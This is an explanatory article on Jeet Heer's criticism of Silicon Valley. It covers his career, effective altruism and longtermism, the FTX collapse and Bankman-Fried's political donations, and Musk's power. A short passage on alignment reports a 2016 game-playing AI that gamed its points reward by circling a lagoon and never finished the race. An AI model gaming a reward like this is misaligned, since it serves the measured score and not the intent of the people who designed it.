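# Jeet Heer's criticism of AI boosterism and Silicon Valley ideology

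## Heer's career and the ideas the columns discuss

Jeet Heer is a Canadian journalist and critic who writes on politics and culture for The Nation, a left-wing American magazine. Since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, Heer has often written about the technology industry, especially the beliefs its richest figures profess and the politicians they fund. By October 2026 this criticism had extended to artificial intelligence and the dispute over whether it will save the world or end it. As a political and cultural writer, Heer devotes far more of the columns to who profits from an idea and where it came from than to how AI systems work.

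Heer first made his name writing about comics. He and Kent Worcester edited *A Comics Studies Reader* (2008), an anthology of criticism and scholarship that won the Peter C. Rollins Book Award, an annual prize for books on popular and American culture. Heer (2010) announced the prize in *Against Purity in Comics (and everywhere else)* on 20 January 2010 and called it the 2009 award, which explains why some biographies date it to 2010.

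Heer's *In Love with Art* (2013) is a short biography of Françoise Mouly, who edited the comics magazine *RAW* with Art Spiegelman and became art editor of The New Yorker. The Publishers Weekly reviewer pointed out that Heer had earlier played down Mouly's work to highlight Spiegelman's, so he was partly correcting himself. His essay collection *Sweet Lechery* (2014) is mostly about literature, with some politics and a few pieces on comics and science fiction.

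Heer then turned mainly to political journalism. He worked at The New Republic; WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, lists him as a senior editor there. The Nation announced his appointment as national-affairs correspondent on 18 June 2019 (*New 'Nation' Editor D.D. Guttenplan Names Jeet Heer National-Affairs Correspondent*). He became a columnist there in 2021, then spent about a year writing mainly on Substack, a platform where readers pay writers directly, while keeping up a monthly column for the magazine. The Nation (2022) announced his full-time return on 18 May 2022 and that day released its first two episodes of his podcast, *The Time of Monsters*, which had moved from Substack.

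Heer's monthly column is called "Morbid Symptoms". According to the 2022 announcement, Heer would also write two shorter dispatches a week, so most of what people loosely call Heer's columns are quick responses to the news. Between 25 October and 18 November 2024, around the presidential election, The Nation's *Jeet Heer* page lists eight articles and two podcast episodes. A writer working at that speed relies on other people's reporting, and Heer mostly adds interpretation.

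### The sentence behind both titles

In 1930, the Italian communist leader Antonio Gramsci wrote in one of Mussolini's prisons that the crisis of the time was that "the old is dying and the new cannot be born". He called this period an interregnum, which properly means the gap between one king's reign and the next, and wrote that it produces "a great variety of morbid symptoms". The column takes its name from this familiar English translation.

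The podcast's name comes from Gramsci less directly. The Nation's 2022 announcement traces both titles to Gramsci and quotes his sentence, which doesn't mention monsters. They come from the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek's version, in which "the new world struggles to be born" and "now is the time of monsters". Heer knows this is a paraphrase, and called it "looser and more suggestive" when introducing the Substack newsletter. In *How the left misread Gramsci*, Žižek (2025) takes responsibility for spreading the paraphrase and finds it pithier than the original.

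The loose version changes the meaning, though. Gramsci's new order *cannot* be born, while Žižek's is struggling to be born and might succeed. A symptom is a sign of illness, whereas a monster is a thing to fight. (Gramsci's Italian, *fenomeni morbosi*, is plainer than either and means only "morbid phenomena".) The difference matters in writing about billionaires, because calling Elon Musk a symptom draws attention to an economy that lets one person grow so rich, while calling him a monster draws attention to Musk himself. Heer's list of monsters in the newsletter is closer to Gramsci, because it names conditions such as plutocracy, authoritarianism and the climate emergency, and no individuals.

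Žižek has since rejected the idea of an interregnum. He finds "something delusional" in the faith that the present is merely a passage to a better order. He argues that this faith lets the left keep seeing history as progress and dismiss Stalinism as bad luck, when Marxism contained the possibility of it from the start. In his view, the truly morbid thing is the image of the new world that people were waiting for.

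Some of Žižek's criticism applies to Heer, whose newsletter invited readers to help bring about the new world. But Heer also admits there that the solutions to the crises he lists "aren't obvious to me", and The Nation describes his interregnum as a period in which either good or evil may prevail. This outlook is much less confident than the faith Žižek has in mind.

### How Heer argues

Heer's most characteristic method is to ask what a thinker stands to lose, as he does in *Christianity's Postliberal Critics*, a review that Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, put online on 10 August 2022. It discusses Matthew Rose's *A World after Liberalism*, which profiles five writers behind today's radical right, including Oswald Spengler, the German writer who predicted the West's decline, and Samuel Francis, an American pundit who wanted to turn the anger of middle-American whites against a managerial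 elite. Their doctrines seem to have little in common, since one of the five is a mystic and another wants Europe to recover a pagan identity. Heer argues that all five experienced the prospect of equality with the non-white world as the destruction of who they were, and that their theories are fantasies they produced in response.

That argument concerns racial privilege, but elsewhere in the review Heer writes about the privilege of wealth. He describes the alliance that held American conservatism together after the 1950s as a bad bargain for its religious members, who received speeches about family values while "the business elite got rich from tax cuts". He also briefly mentions the investor Peter Thiel, as a "libertarian plutocrat", in a list of living thinkers of this kind. Heer later devoted a column to Thiel.

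Heer's second habit is to look for precedents. Rose credits the American fascist Francis Parker Yockey with an innovative kind of antisemitism, and Heer replies that Yockey was repeating the old myth that Jews were behind Bolshevism. Rose also draws a firm line between respectable conservatives and radicals, and Heer answers that National Review, the respectable side's own magazine, published the Holocaust denier Revilo Oliver in its early days. This habit is the stronger of the two because readers can check whether the earlier text exists.

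Arguments from interest are harder to test, and it is well known that showing why someone wants to believe something does not show that it is false. According to Rose's summary, for example, Spengler predicted in 1933 that Asian, African and Latin American nations, equipped with Western science, would approach parity with the West around the turn of the millennium. The fear of losing privilege may explain why Spengler dreaded this, but it was not a bad forecast. Heer seems to recognize this, since he calls Spengler the only original and important thinker of the five.

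*Fredric Jameson Named the System We Are Still Fighting* (Heer, 2024), an obituary of the Marxist literary critic, opens with Jameson and some friends visiting the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick in 1974. They drank beer and argued amiably about Dick's novels. Dick then wrote to the FBI to report them as part of a communist plot he had imagined, run by the Polish novelist Stanislaw Lem. Jameson learned of this in 1991 but kept praising the novels.

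Heer tells the story because he thinks Jameson learned from Dick's novels. Dick's characters discover that their small-town worlds are fake, and Jameson saw in this a picture of an economy that had come to run on images and copies. Heer suggests that some key ideas in Jameson's 1984 essay on postmodernism grew out of this reading. The evidence is that the themes are similar and that Jameson had written about Dick in those terms two years earlier, which makes the influence plausible but doesn't quite prove it.

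The obituary also praises Jameson for holding that there is no point in refuting a rival system unless you "also absorb what was true in it". Heer notes that Marx learned from liberal economists and from Balzac, a royalist. Heer had made a similar point about cartoonists ten years earlier, in *A Conversation with Jeet Heer*, an October 2014 interview with Alex Dueben. He objected to dismissing Harold Gray, the right-wing creator of *Little Orphan Annie*, as a fascist, because Gray's strip was friendlier to immigrants and minorities than almost any other of its day. Applying this standard to Silicon Valley means knowing the industry's favourite philosophies at their best, which is demanding for someone who writes two dispatches a week.

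### The ideas at issue

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. If a donor had $5,000 and no particular cause in mind, an effective altruist would tell the donor to compare charities by results, and would probably recommend malaria prevention in Africa. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that a few thousand dollars spent on this can save a life.

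Earning to give means taking a highly paid career in order to donate much of the income. For example, a graduate might turn down a job at a charity, join a trading firm at $300,000 a year and give away half. The $150,000 pays two or three charity workers, and somebody else fills the job the graduate turned down. The reasoning holds only if the trading does no serious harm and the graduate keeps giving. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was the best-known person to do this, and Heer's first column on him appeared on 18 November 2022.

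Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. A simple example of acting on it is burying nuclear waste so that it will still be safe in ten thousand years. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, gave a short argument for the view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022): future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives better.

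The first claim is hard to deny. If you leave broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it, the cut is just as bad whether it happens tomorrow or in a hundred years. For the second, MacAskill supposes that humanity stays at its present size and lasts about a million years, as long as a typical mammal species. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which leaves 700,000. With eight billion people per lifetime of roughly seventy years, about 80 trillion people would live in that time, or ten thousand for everyone now alive.

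Most of the disagreement is about the third claim. Critics doubt that anyone can foresee the effects of an action over centuries, let alone hundreds of thousands of years. Longtermists reply that extinction is an exception, since we know what it would do to the future. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves have also defended a stronger thesis, that effects on the far future are the *most* important feature of our choices today. An objection to this stronger thesis may not apply to the modest one.

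An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered virus that could kill everyone would qualify, but the Black Death did not, because Europe recovered. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone also prevents future generations from existing.

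In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He put the risk from AI that does not share human aims at one in ten, the largest part of that total. These figures are his judgements, not measurements, but they help to explain why people who began by funding malaria nets ended up funding computer science.

The research they fund is largely on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that its researchers had trained to play a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to race but rewarded it for points, and it scored well by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, without ever finishing the race.

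AI doom is the view that advanced AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity. Critics use the phrase dismissively. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put an extreme form of the view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person can worry about this without being a longtermist. If the danger is a decade away, most of the people it threatens are already alive, and ordinary concern for them is enough. So even a successful attack on longtermism does little to weaken the case for AI doom.

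AI boosterism is the promotion of AI as certain to bring benefits and advance rapidly, usually by people with a stake in it. For example, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, declared in an October 2023 manifesto that any slowing of AI would cost lives, and he likened those deaths to murder. His certainty and financial interest make this boosterism. Predicting fast progress is not boosterism in itself, and an investor with a financial interest can still be right about the technology.

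Heer had written about utopias and dystopias before AI became his subject. He argued in *Utopia and Dystopia Are Twins* (July 2021) that both kinds of story come from criticism of the present. His example was Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which starts with the war and poverty of More's Europe and a warning that sheep would soon be eating people if landowners kept enclosing farmland.

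## FTX and effective altruism, 2022–2023

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, a business where customers deposited money and traded digital currencies. Sam Bankman-Fried and a few partners opened it in 2019, after setting up a trading firm called Alameda Research. Unlike a bank, which lends out most of its deposits, an exchange should keep all of its customers' money available for withdrawal. FTX had let Alameda take billions of dollars of its customers' money.

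In early November 2022 someone leaked Alameda's balance sheet, customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. William MacAskill, who had introduced Bankman-Fried to effective altruism, told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg that over a million people could not get their money out (*What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal*, 2024).

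Heer's first column on the collapse appeared in The Nation a week after the bankruptcy. It opens with Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, who had gone to the Bahamas that April for an FTX conference. Photographs show them in formal clothes beside their host, Sam Bankman-Fried, who wore shorts and a T-shirt. "The plutocrat was king; the politicians were courtiers," Heer writes. Bankman-Fried had given Democrats at least $40 million for the 2022 midterm elections, which made him their second-largest donor. Heer grants that Republicans were even more likely to take crypto money, but he thinks the scandal hurts Democrats more because they claim to restrain business, while Republicans openly favour it.

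### Philanthropy as a shield

In November, Heer mainly argues that Bankman-Fried's good works protected a business that wanted light regulation. He cites The Lever, an investigative news site, on a lobby group that FTX helped launch. The group wanted the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to be the crypto industry's only regulator. That agency is much smaller and less well funded than the Securities and Exchange Commission. Heer also reports that Bankman-Fried's colleagues spent $70 million lobbying for pandemic prevention and crypto deregulation.

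Heer's best evidence is the messages Bankman-Fried sent to Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist, after FTX's bankruptcy. As Heer quotes them, Bankman-Fried called his public support for good regulation "just PR" and added "fuck regulators". When Piper asked whether the ethics had been mostly a front, he replied that this wasn't all of it, "but it's a lot".

Bankman-Fried soon wrote on Twitter that he had been venting to a friend, had not expected her to publish the messages and had put some things too strongly. It's hard to know how seriously to take the messages. People are often franker in private, but a man whose reputation has just collapsed may also prefer looking cynical to looking foolish. The remark about regulators is at least consistent with the lobbying. The remark about ethics is vaguer, and he said even then that the ethics were not entirely a front.

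Matthew Yglesias, a centrist journalist who writes the newsletter *Slow Boring*, had taken the opposite view in May 2022. He argued that Bankman-Fried's crypto businesses existed to finance effective altruism, and noted that Bankman-Fried was raised by a leading consequentialist, an ethicist who judges actions by their results. Heer replies, correctly, that having an ethicist for a parent doesn't make anyone ethical. But he doesn't really answer Yglesias's other point, that Bankman-Fried was blogging about utilitarianism as a student.

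MacAskill's recollections support Yglesias. He met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when the term "effective altruism" was new, and six months later saw him take an internship at the trading firm Jane Street to earn money to give away. If Bankman-Fried's belief was fake, MacAskill told Greenberg, it was "the most wild long con ever". MacAskill has an obvious interest in thinking the belief was sincere, since otherwise a student fooled him for ten years. But FTX didn't open until 2019, so Bankman-Fried didn't need a cover story for it in 2012.

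Heer's criticism doesn't depend on the belief being fake, though, because a sincere philanthropist can shield a business as well as a hypocrite can, and is probably more convincing to senators. The evidence supports his claim that the philanthropy gave FTX cover. It is weaker for his later claim about the philanthropy's purpose, that it was "so clearly a vehicle for keeping cryptocurrency deregulated".

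The two writers also disagreed about whether the money had done any good. On 17 November 2022 Yglesias wrote that no one person was responsible for Joe Biden's victory in 2020, but that without Bankman-Fried's money Donald Trump might plausibly still be president. These claims are consistent, though Heer calls them incoherent. In a five-to-four vote, each of the five majority votes is necessary, but none is enough alone. Heer's other objection, about the size of the donations, is stronger. The 2020 elections cost about $14 billion, and Heer later put Bankman-Fried's donations to Biden's effort at a little over $5 million, less than a twentieth of one per cent of the total. The race was close in a few states, but it is generous to call it plausible that his money decided the result.

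### Whether the rich know best

Heer's second argument is that effective altruism rests on the idea that "the rich know best", and that it assumes the people who make the most money have humanity's long-term interest at heart. His evidence is mostly Bankman-Fried's philistinism. Bankman-Fried had told an interviewer for the investment firm Sequoia Capital that anyone who writes a book should have written a six-paragraph blog post instead. This is weak evidence about the movement, because its founders, MacAskill and Toby Ord, had both written books.

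The charge misdescribes the doctrine. Effective altruists think that donors, including rich ones, usually choose badly and should defer to evidence. They hope to dissuade a millionaire who wants to pay for an opera house. Heer also misnames earning to give as "giving by earning". This small slip makes getting rich sound like the gift itself, which is close to the view he goes on to attack.

The charge is more convincing as a description of how the movement ran. When donors earn to give, their wealth depends on the market, but they decide how much to give and through whom. Bankman-Fried put his own money into the FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised without pay. MacAskill remembers him as arrogant and says he did not change his mind even when everyone else disagreed. In mid-2022, Bankman-Fried told the fund's head that he wanted to give less than planned, and the fund had to scale back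 its plans.

The philosopher Alice Crary makes a more careful case in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, her essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*. She lists the Future Fund's commitments to organizations connected with MacAskill: $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, and about $7 million in fellowships, prizes and the like. She accepts the usual complaint that the movement flattered its donors and ignored where their wealth came from, but calls that complaint "desperately incomplete".

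Crary objects to the way effective altruists compare single interventions by the wellbeing each produces. The method suits choosing between malaria nets and vitamin tablets, but not judging a campaign for land reform, whose worth depends on a country's history and on who owns what. So money goes to relieving poverty rather than to people trying to change the system that produced both the poverty and the donor's wealth. Some effective altruists answer that nothing in principle stops them from evaluating social movements. Crary thinks their detached point of view prevents this, because it leaves out the history needed to recognize an injustice.

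She probably overstates this. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder close to the movement, funded criminal justice reform in the United States for years. But her argument, unlike Heer's slogan, explains how people who don't believe that the rich know best might still leave great wealth unquestioned.

Heer returned to the philosophy on 30 November 2022, in a podcast episode with David Klion, an editor at the magazine Jewish Currents. *Democrats and the Crypto Meltdown* (Heer, 2022) lists the subjects as effective altruism, longtermism, "plutocratic philanthropy" and Yglesias's part in improving Bankman-Fried's image. Heer and Klion also asked whether Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is an example of longtermism.

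In Frank Herbert's *Dune*, a religious order has spent many generations breeding families together to produce a superhuman leader, and ecologists plan to turn a desert planet green over several centuries. The leader arrives a generation early, escapes the order's control and sets off a holy war. Herbert's characters think in the long term, but the plot supports critics who doubt that anyone can steer events so far ahead. A longtermist could reply that preventing extinction requires much less control over the future than breeding a superhuman leader does.

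### Reactionary centrism

By December, Heer was more interested in the Democratic Party's internal quarrels. In *The Crypto Scandal Is Also an Opportunity for the Left*, he calls Bankman-Fried a "financier of the counterrevolution" against the progressives who had followed Bernie Sanders into politics. He cites a North Carolina primary in which Valerie Foushee beat the progressive Nida Allam with help from two super PACs, which can spend without limit on an election if they don't coordinate with the candidate. The super PAC of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, spent over $2 million, and Protect Our Future, which Bankman-Fried bankrolled, spent about $1 million. Heer admits that Bankman-Fried also funded the progressive Maxwell Frost in Florida, but treats this as a donor buying access everywhere.

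In the third column, *Why It's Okay for Progressives to Enjoy Sam Bankman-Fried's Downfall*, published in early 2023, Heer calls the counterrevolution "reactionary centrism". He borrows the term from the political analyst Aaron Huertas and applies it to Democratic donors and strategists who mainly fight their party's left. His main evidence comes from Max Berger, a progressive strategist who analysed election filings and found that over 75 per cent of what Bankman-Fried gave to Democrats in 2022 went to groups that spent nearly everything on contested Democratic primaries. Heer concludes that the money went "mainly on squashing the rising left wing of the party".

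That doesn't follow from Berger's figure, which is the share of the money that went into primaries, regardless of which side it helped. Three quarters of $40 million is about $30 million, and Bankman-Fried had given $23 million to Protect Our Future alone by the end of June 2022. So most of the 75 per cent probably went to this one super PAC, and we can look at whom it supported.

Protect Our Future's favourite candidate by far was Carrick Flynn, who ran in Oregon's new 6th congressional district. Flynn was a political newcomer from the effective altruist world who had worked at research centres on the risks of new technology and said that preventing pandemics was his first priority. The PAC spent $11.4 million on his behalf, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022). This was a record for one PAC backing a candidate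 in a House primary. The total seems to include roughly $940,000 spent attacking his rival Andrea Salinas, a state legislator.

Another $846,000 went through Justice Unites Us, a group whose stated purpose was to support Asian Americans in politics, although Flynn is white. The group did not have to disclose until after the vote that the money came from Protect Our Future.

Salinas led Flynn by 41 per cent to 19 in the early returns, and Flynn conceded that night, as Willamette Week reported in *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022).

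In his November column, Heer says Bankman-Fried worked with AIPAC against a Democrat in this race, but he gives no evidence that AIPAC took part. He could have made more of the party establishment siding with its new donor against a local politician. House Majority PAC, the party's main fund for House races, bought about $1 million of advertising for Flynn. Six rival candidates condemned this in a joint statement, reported in OPB's *National Democrats choose favorite via PAC* (2022). Salinas told Axios it was "a huge slap in the face" (*Pelosi PAC blasted for meddling in Oregon primary*, 2022). The same fund took $6 million from Bankman-Fried during the 2022 campaign.

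Bankman-Fried's spending is hard to explain if he mainly wanted to beat the left. Five days before the Oregon vote, Willamette Week's *Where Else Sam Bankman-Fried Has Scattered His Cryptocurrency Fortune* (2022) reported that Protect Our Future had spent $10.3 million supporting Flynn and $1 million supporting Shontel Brown in Ohio. Brown's opponent, Nina Turner, had co-chaired Sanders's 2020 campaign and was an obvious target for a reactionary centrist, yet the super PAC spent only about a tenth as much on that race. It also took account of endorsements by Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobby group that Bankman-Fried's brother ran.

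Giving for a cause explains the Oregon race much better than an interest in crypto does. Bankman-Fried passed over Cody Reynolds, a cryptocurrency investor who was one of the six rivals who signed the protest. Flynn was one of very few candidates anywhere who had made pandemics his main subject. By late July, Salinas was still the only Democrat that Protect Our Future had spent money to defeat.

The other races give Heer's argument mixed support. It is stronger for Brown and Foushee, because Turner and Allam could presumably have supported pandemic research too, so that cause alone doesn't explain why Bankman-Fried backed their opponents. But Protect Our Future also spent $1.9 million in Georgia on Lucy McBath, whose opponent belonged to the party's moderate Blue Dog group, and endorsed Jasmine Crockett in Texas, whom HuffPost described as a progressive favourite.

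Heer also reports that another FTX executive, Ryan Salame, gave Republicans $13.4 million, and Bankman-Fried claimed in a November 2022 interview that he had secretly given them about as much as he gave Democrats. Bankman-Fried is not a reliable witness, but if he was telling the truth, the wish to buy access explains more of the total than support for any faction does. Heer's general complaint still holds, because voters can object to the fact that one man's money nearly overwhelmed a primary in a state where he did not live, whatever his motive.

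### The effective altruists' replies

MacAskill condemned Bankman-Fried on Twitter the day FTX went bankrupt. He wrote that if FTX had misused customers' money, Bankman-Fried had ignored the movement's insistence on honesty, and he described his rage and self-hatred. He then said little in public for over a year, because a charity he had co-founded, and whose board he sat on, had hired lawyers to investigate its ties to FTX and wanted the people involved to stay quiet.

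The Washington Post's editorial board argued that one allegedly fraudulent donor "does not discredit the entire effective-altruism movement", since most members were furious, repudiated him quickly and thought hard about what had gone wrong. But it criticized longtermism as "an arid conception of giving".

The editorial is right that a donor's fraud cannot refute an ethical view. If a bishop steals from the collection plate, we learn about the bishop and perhaps about how his church handles money, but not about whether God exists. The fraud would bear on the view if the view implied that the fraud was right. This is a serious worry about utilitarianism, which requires people to produce the most wellbeing and has no absolute rule against lying or stealing.

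Bankman-Fried gave some grounds for the worry. Greenberg recalls an interview in which Bankman-Fried said he would bet the whole world on slightly favourable odds. If each bet has a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it, the expected value is 0.51 × 2, or 1.02 worlds. Someone who cares only about expected value will therefore take the bet, and will take it again after winning. After ten rounds the expected value is about 1.22 worlds, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840.

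MacAskill replies that the fraud was a terrible bet even on utilitarian grounds, given how many people it hurt. He adds that nobody should be certain of utilitarianism, and that utilitarians have argued for centuries that firm moral rules usually produce better results than case-by-case calculation. He had half expected the trial to turn up a spreadsheet weighing the costs and benefits of fraud, but says the events as he best understands them don't fit a careful plan. He cites Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor who found that white-collar criminals often act without much thought, because the harm is distant and looks like numbers on a screen.

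This defends the theory well, but the culture around it less completely. MacAskill himself worries that Bankman-Fried paid too little attention to what could go wrong, and that doing good may have made him feel entitled to do wrong. A movement that praises ambition and large bets could encourage both, even if nobody in it recommended fraud.

The fraud can count as evidence about how well the movement's institutions vetted donors. There was a warning in 2017, when several of Alameda's staff told Bankman-Fried that they would leave if he didn't. They thought he was reckless and uninterested in management, and they ended up leaving. MacAskill, who knew some of them, now sees the dispute as a foreshadowing, but he points out that one of those who left later kept most of his life savings on FTX. Leading investment firms also missed the fraud, as did the financial writer Michael Lewis, who was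 following Bankman-Fried around for a book.

Effective altruists were no worse at detecting fraud than people with more money at stake, but they look worse for how much they came to depend on Sam Bankman-Fried and for what they gave him in return. MacAskill insisted on the name Future Fund because he thought it a mistake to tie a foundation to a crypto company. The name protected the charity's reputation, but the company still benefited from its association with the charity. Heer's first argument is strongest on this point.

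### The court case and the repayments

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following year. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. The judges wrote that he had spent customers' funds on "real estate, political contributions, and investments" (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). This matched Heer's suspicion in December 2022 that the politicians were holding other people's money.

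In the same column, Heer wrongly described the victims as "notably FTX shareholders", when most of the money belonged to customers. Kaplan put customers' losses at about $8 billion, investors' at $1.7 billion and lenders' at $1.3 billion. The difference matters because shareholders accept the risk that a company will fail, whereas most of the customers thought they were only storing their money.

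Many customers have since recovered their money, at least by the bankruptcy estate's valuation. By the summer of 2026, the estate's scheduled payments came to 105 per cent of approved customer claims, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). The estate values those claims at the prices of 11 November 2022, when bitcoin was worth about $17,000. Someone who had one bitcoin on FTX would therefore receive roughly $18,000, although a bitcoin was worth about $70,000 when Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried. Shareholders waited longer. The FTX Recovery Trust (2026) scheduled the first payments to preferred shareholders for May 2026.

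Bankman-Fried argues that FTX was always solvent and that he stole nothing. ABC News reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) that the appeals court said he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, no matter how strongly he believed he might return it.

In September 2026 Sam Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review his case, and the government had until 16 November to respond. He has also applied for a presidential pardon, which Trump has said he will not grant. According to Bitcoin Magazine, he cannot leave prison before 2044 unless he is pardoned or wins in court.

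## Musk, Thiel and Silicon Valley's turn to Trump, 2022–2025

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter two weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy. It looked like a poor investment because, according to Social Europe's *Killing Twitter* (2022), Twitter had made no profit in eight of the previous ten years, and Musk had borrowed $13 billion to buy it.

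Heer thought Musk's purchase of Twitter made neither business nor political sense. In *Elon Musk's Big Twitter Adventure Will End in Disaster*, he argued that advertisers want a site free of abuse, while Musk's right-wing admirers would call any clean-up censorship. He granted that Musk might want power rather than money, and would be a "kingmaker" if the site helped to re-elect Donald Trump. But he expected users to stop posting once they felt they were serving a political party. Right-wing sites such as Parler and Gab had already failed, partly because they had no liberals for users to provoke.

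Musk's political influence grew instead. His super PAC spent more than $260 million on electing Trump in 2024, according to Axios' *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (2026), and Trump then gave him a large role in the government. It is unclear how many votes X (formerly Twitter) changed, so Heer may still be right about the platform. But he expected Musk's influence to shrink along with his money, even though he noted in the same column that Musk could lose a fortune every year without going broke.

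### A state within a state

By September 2023 Heer took Musk's power much more seriously. *Elon Musk Is a Threat to Democracy* (Heer, 2023) lists public functions that depended on Musk's companies. SpaceX was NASA's only means of sending crews into space from American soil, and the Pentagon relied on its rockets to launch satellites. Tesla had built so many charging stations that the Biden administration softened a charging standard Musk disliked. Most of this comes from Ronan Farrow's profile of Musk in The New Yorker, which Heer quotes at length.

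Heer calls Musk "a state within the state", meaning that he set policy where other citizens could only argue for it. The main example is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which Ukraine's army used. CNN, citing a forthcoming biography by Walter Isaacson, reported that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off Starlink near Crimea to stop a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Isaacson corrected this within days, saying that the service had never covered Crimea and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it.

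Refusing a service is less drastic than cutting it off during an attack. But most of Heer's argument still holds after the correction, because one businessman was still deciding what an American ally's army could do. Heer also says that he, like Musk, favours negotiations with Russia, so he clearly isn't objecting to the policy Musk preferred.

In a conversation at the Carnegie Endowment, the technology writer Ben Tarnoff explains why governments accept this dependence. He thinks Musk sells "sovereignty through technology", the hope that a country can become more self-reliant by using his infrastructure, although doing so makes it reliant on Musk.

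Heer blames privatization and argues that government agencies could build the rockets and electric cars themselves. He says NASA once built the rockets and that China makes far more electric cars with the help of subsidies. But private contractors such as Boeing built the rockets that took NASA's astronauts to the moon, and China's largest electric carmaker, BYD, is also private. These examples support subsidies and having several suppliers better than they support public manufacturing.

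Heer hardly mentions xAI, Musk's AI company, or its chatbot Grok in these columns. The Nation (2026) did criticize Grok that January for producing sexualized images. X had put its image generator behind a paywall, but people could still use it on Grok's own website and app.

### The "coup" of 2025

*Who Will Stop Elon Musk's Coup?* (Heer, 2025), published two weeks after Trump's second inauguration, attributes Musk's power to the president. Trump had created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order, without Congress, and put Musk in charge of it. Heer reports that Musk's team had forced its way into the Treasury, the foreign aid agency USAID, and the agencies that manage federal staff and property. The team could see people's Social Security numbers and the payments they received. Musk boasted of shutting down "illegal payments" after someone posted a list of grants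 to Lutheran organizations.

Heer's objection is constitutional. Congress decides what the government spends, and a president who refuses to spend the money is taking over that power. The word "coup" comes from the Democratic strategist Waleed Shahid and the political scientist Seth Masket, both of whom Heer quotes. The economist Nathan Tankus raises the most specific fear, that control of the Treasury's computers would let Musk stop payments without the cooperation of the agency concerned. Tankus was describing what might happen next; the Financial Times report that Heer cites says only that Musk had apparently gained access to *review* the payments system.

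Masket and Heer also call Musk a private citizen, but he was a "special government employee", a temporary status that YES! Magazine's *Who's Going to Stop Elon Musk?* mentions in introducing an interview with Heer about the column. This doesn't affect the constitutional argument, because the status gives no one power over spending that Congress has approved. Trump promised to keep Musk away from any work that posed a conflict of interest (Michigan Public, 2025), but Trump himself would decide what counted as a conflict.

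"Coup" is still a misleading word for something the president invited. Musk promised to cut federal spending by $2 trillion, then by $1 trillion, but according to Econlib he cut less than 20 per cent of the smaller figure. He and Trump fell out publicly in June 2025. Trump threatened Musk's government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carried NASA's crews, though neither carried out his threat. Musk's power over the Treasury had depended on Trump's favour, but SpaceX still gave him leverage over Trump. Heer's 2023 analysis has therefore held up better than his 2025 analysis.

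Some Democrats were tempted to welcome Musk after he broke with Trump. Heer (2025), in *Now That He's Turned on Trump, Should Democrats Align With Elon Musk?*, told them not to, arguing that Musk was still "a corrupt plutocrat". Musk threatened to found his own party, then dropped the plan and made up with Trump, according to CNN's *Elon Musk's super PAC starts spending to help GOP in midterms* (2026).

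In May 2025 Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending. Mesa (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* that he had given $445.6 million to Republican causes by 14 October 2026. More than $200 million went into the Texas Senate race, where James Talarico became the first Democrat to win since 1988. Democrats took both houses of Congress. Porter (2026) writes in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed* that by December the defeats had strained Musk's relationship with Trump again.

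The results show that even Musk, the largest donor in American history, can lose badly. They are weaker evidence about his hold on the Republicans, who had depended on his super PAC to turn out their voters in Texas. Rogelberg (2026), in *He basically gets to steer a political party*, puts his total at $474 million and quotes an expert on political spending who says such money also sets the agenda.

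### Donors in both parties

Heer is also rude about Democratic donors, so his attacks on Musk don't look like ordinary partisanship. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a director of Microsoft, gave $7 million to a leading Democratic PAC in 2024. He also told CNN that Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was "not helping America", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported. The FTC enforces competition law, and under Khan it had sued to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision Blizzard.

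In *Kamala Harris Needs to Put Arrogant Plutocratic Donors in Their Place*, Heer (2024) objects to Hoffman's demand that Harris replace Khan, criticizes Harris's advisers for approaching crypto companies, and reminds Democrats of their embarrassment over Bankman-Fried. He wants Harris to denounce such donors publicly and predicts that this would "solidify her path to victory". He notes that more than two thirds of Americans supported antitrust laws and that small donors were giving her record sums. Harris lost without trying this, so his prediction remains untested.

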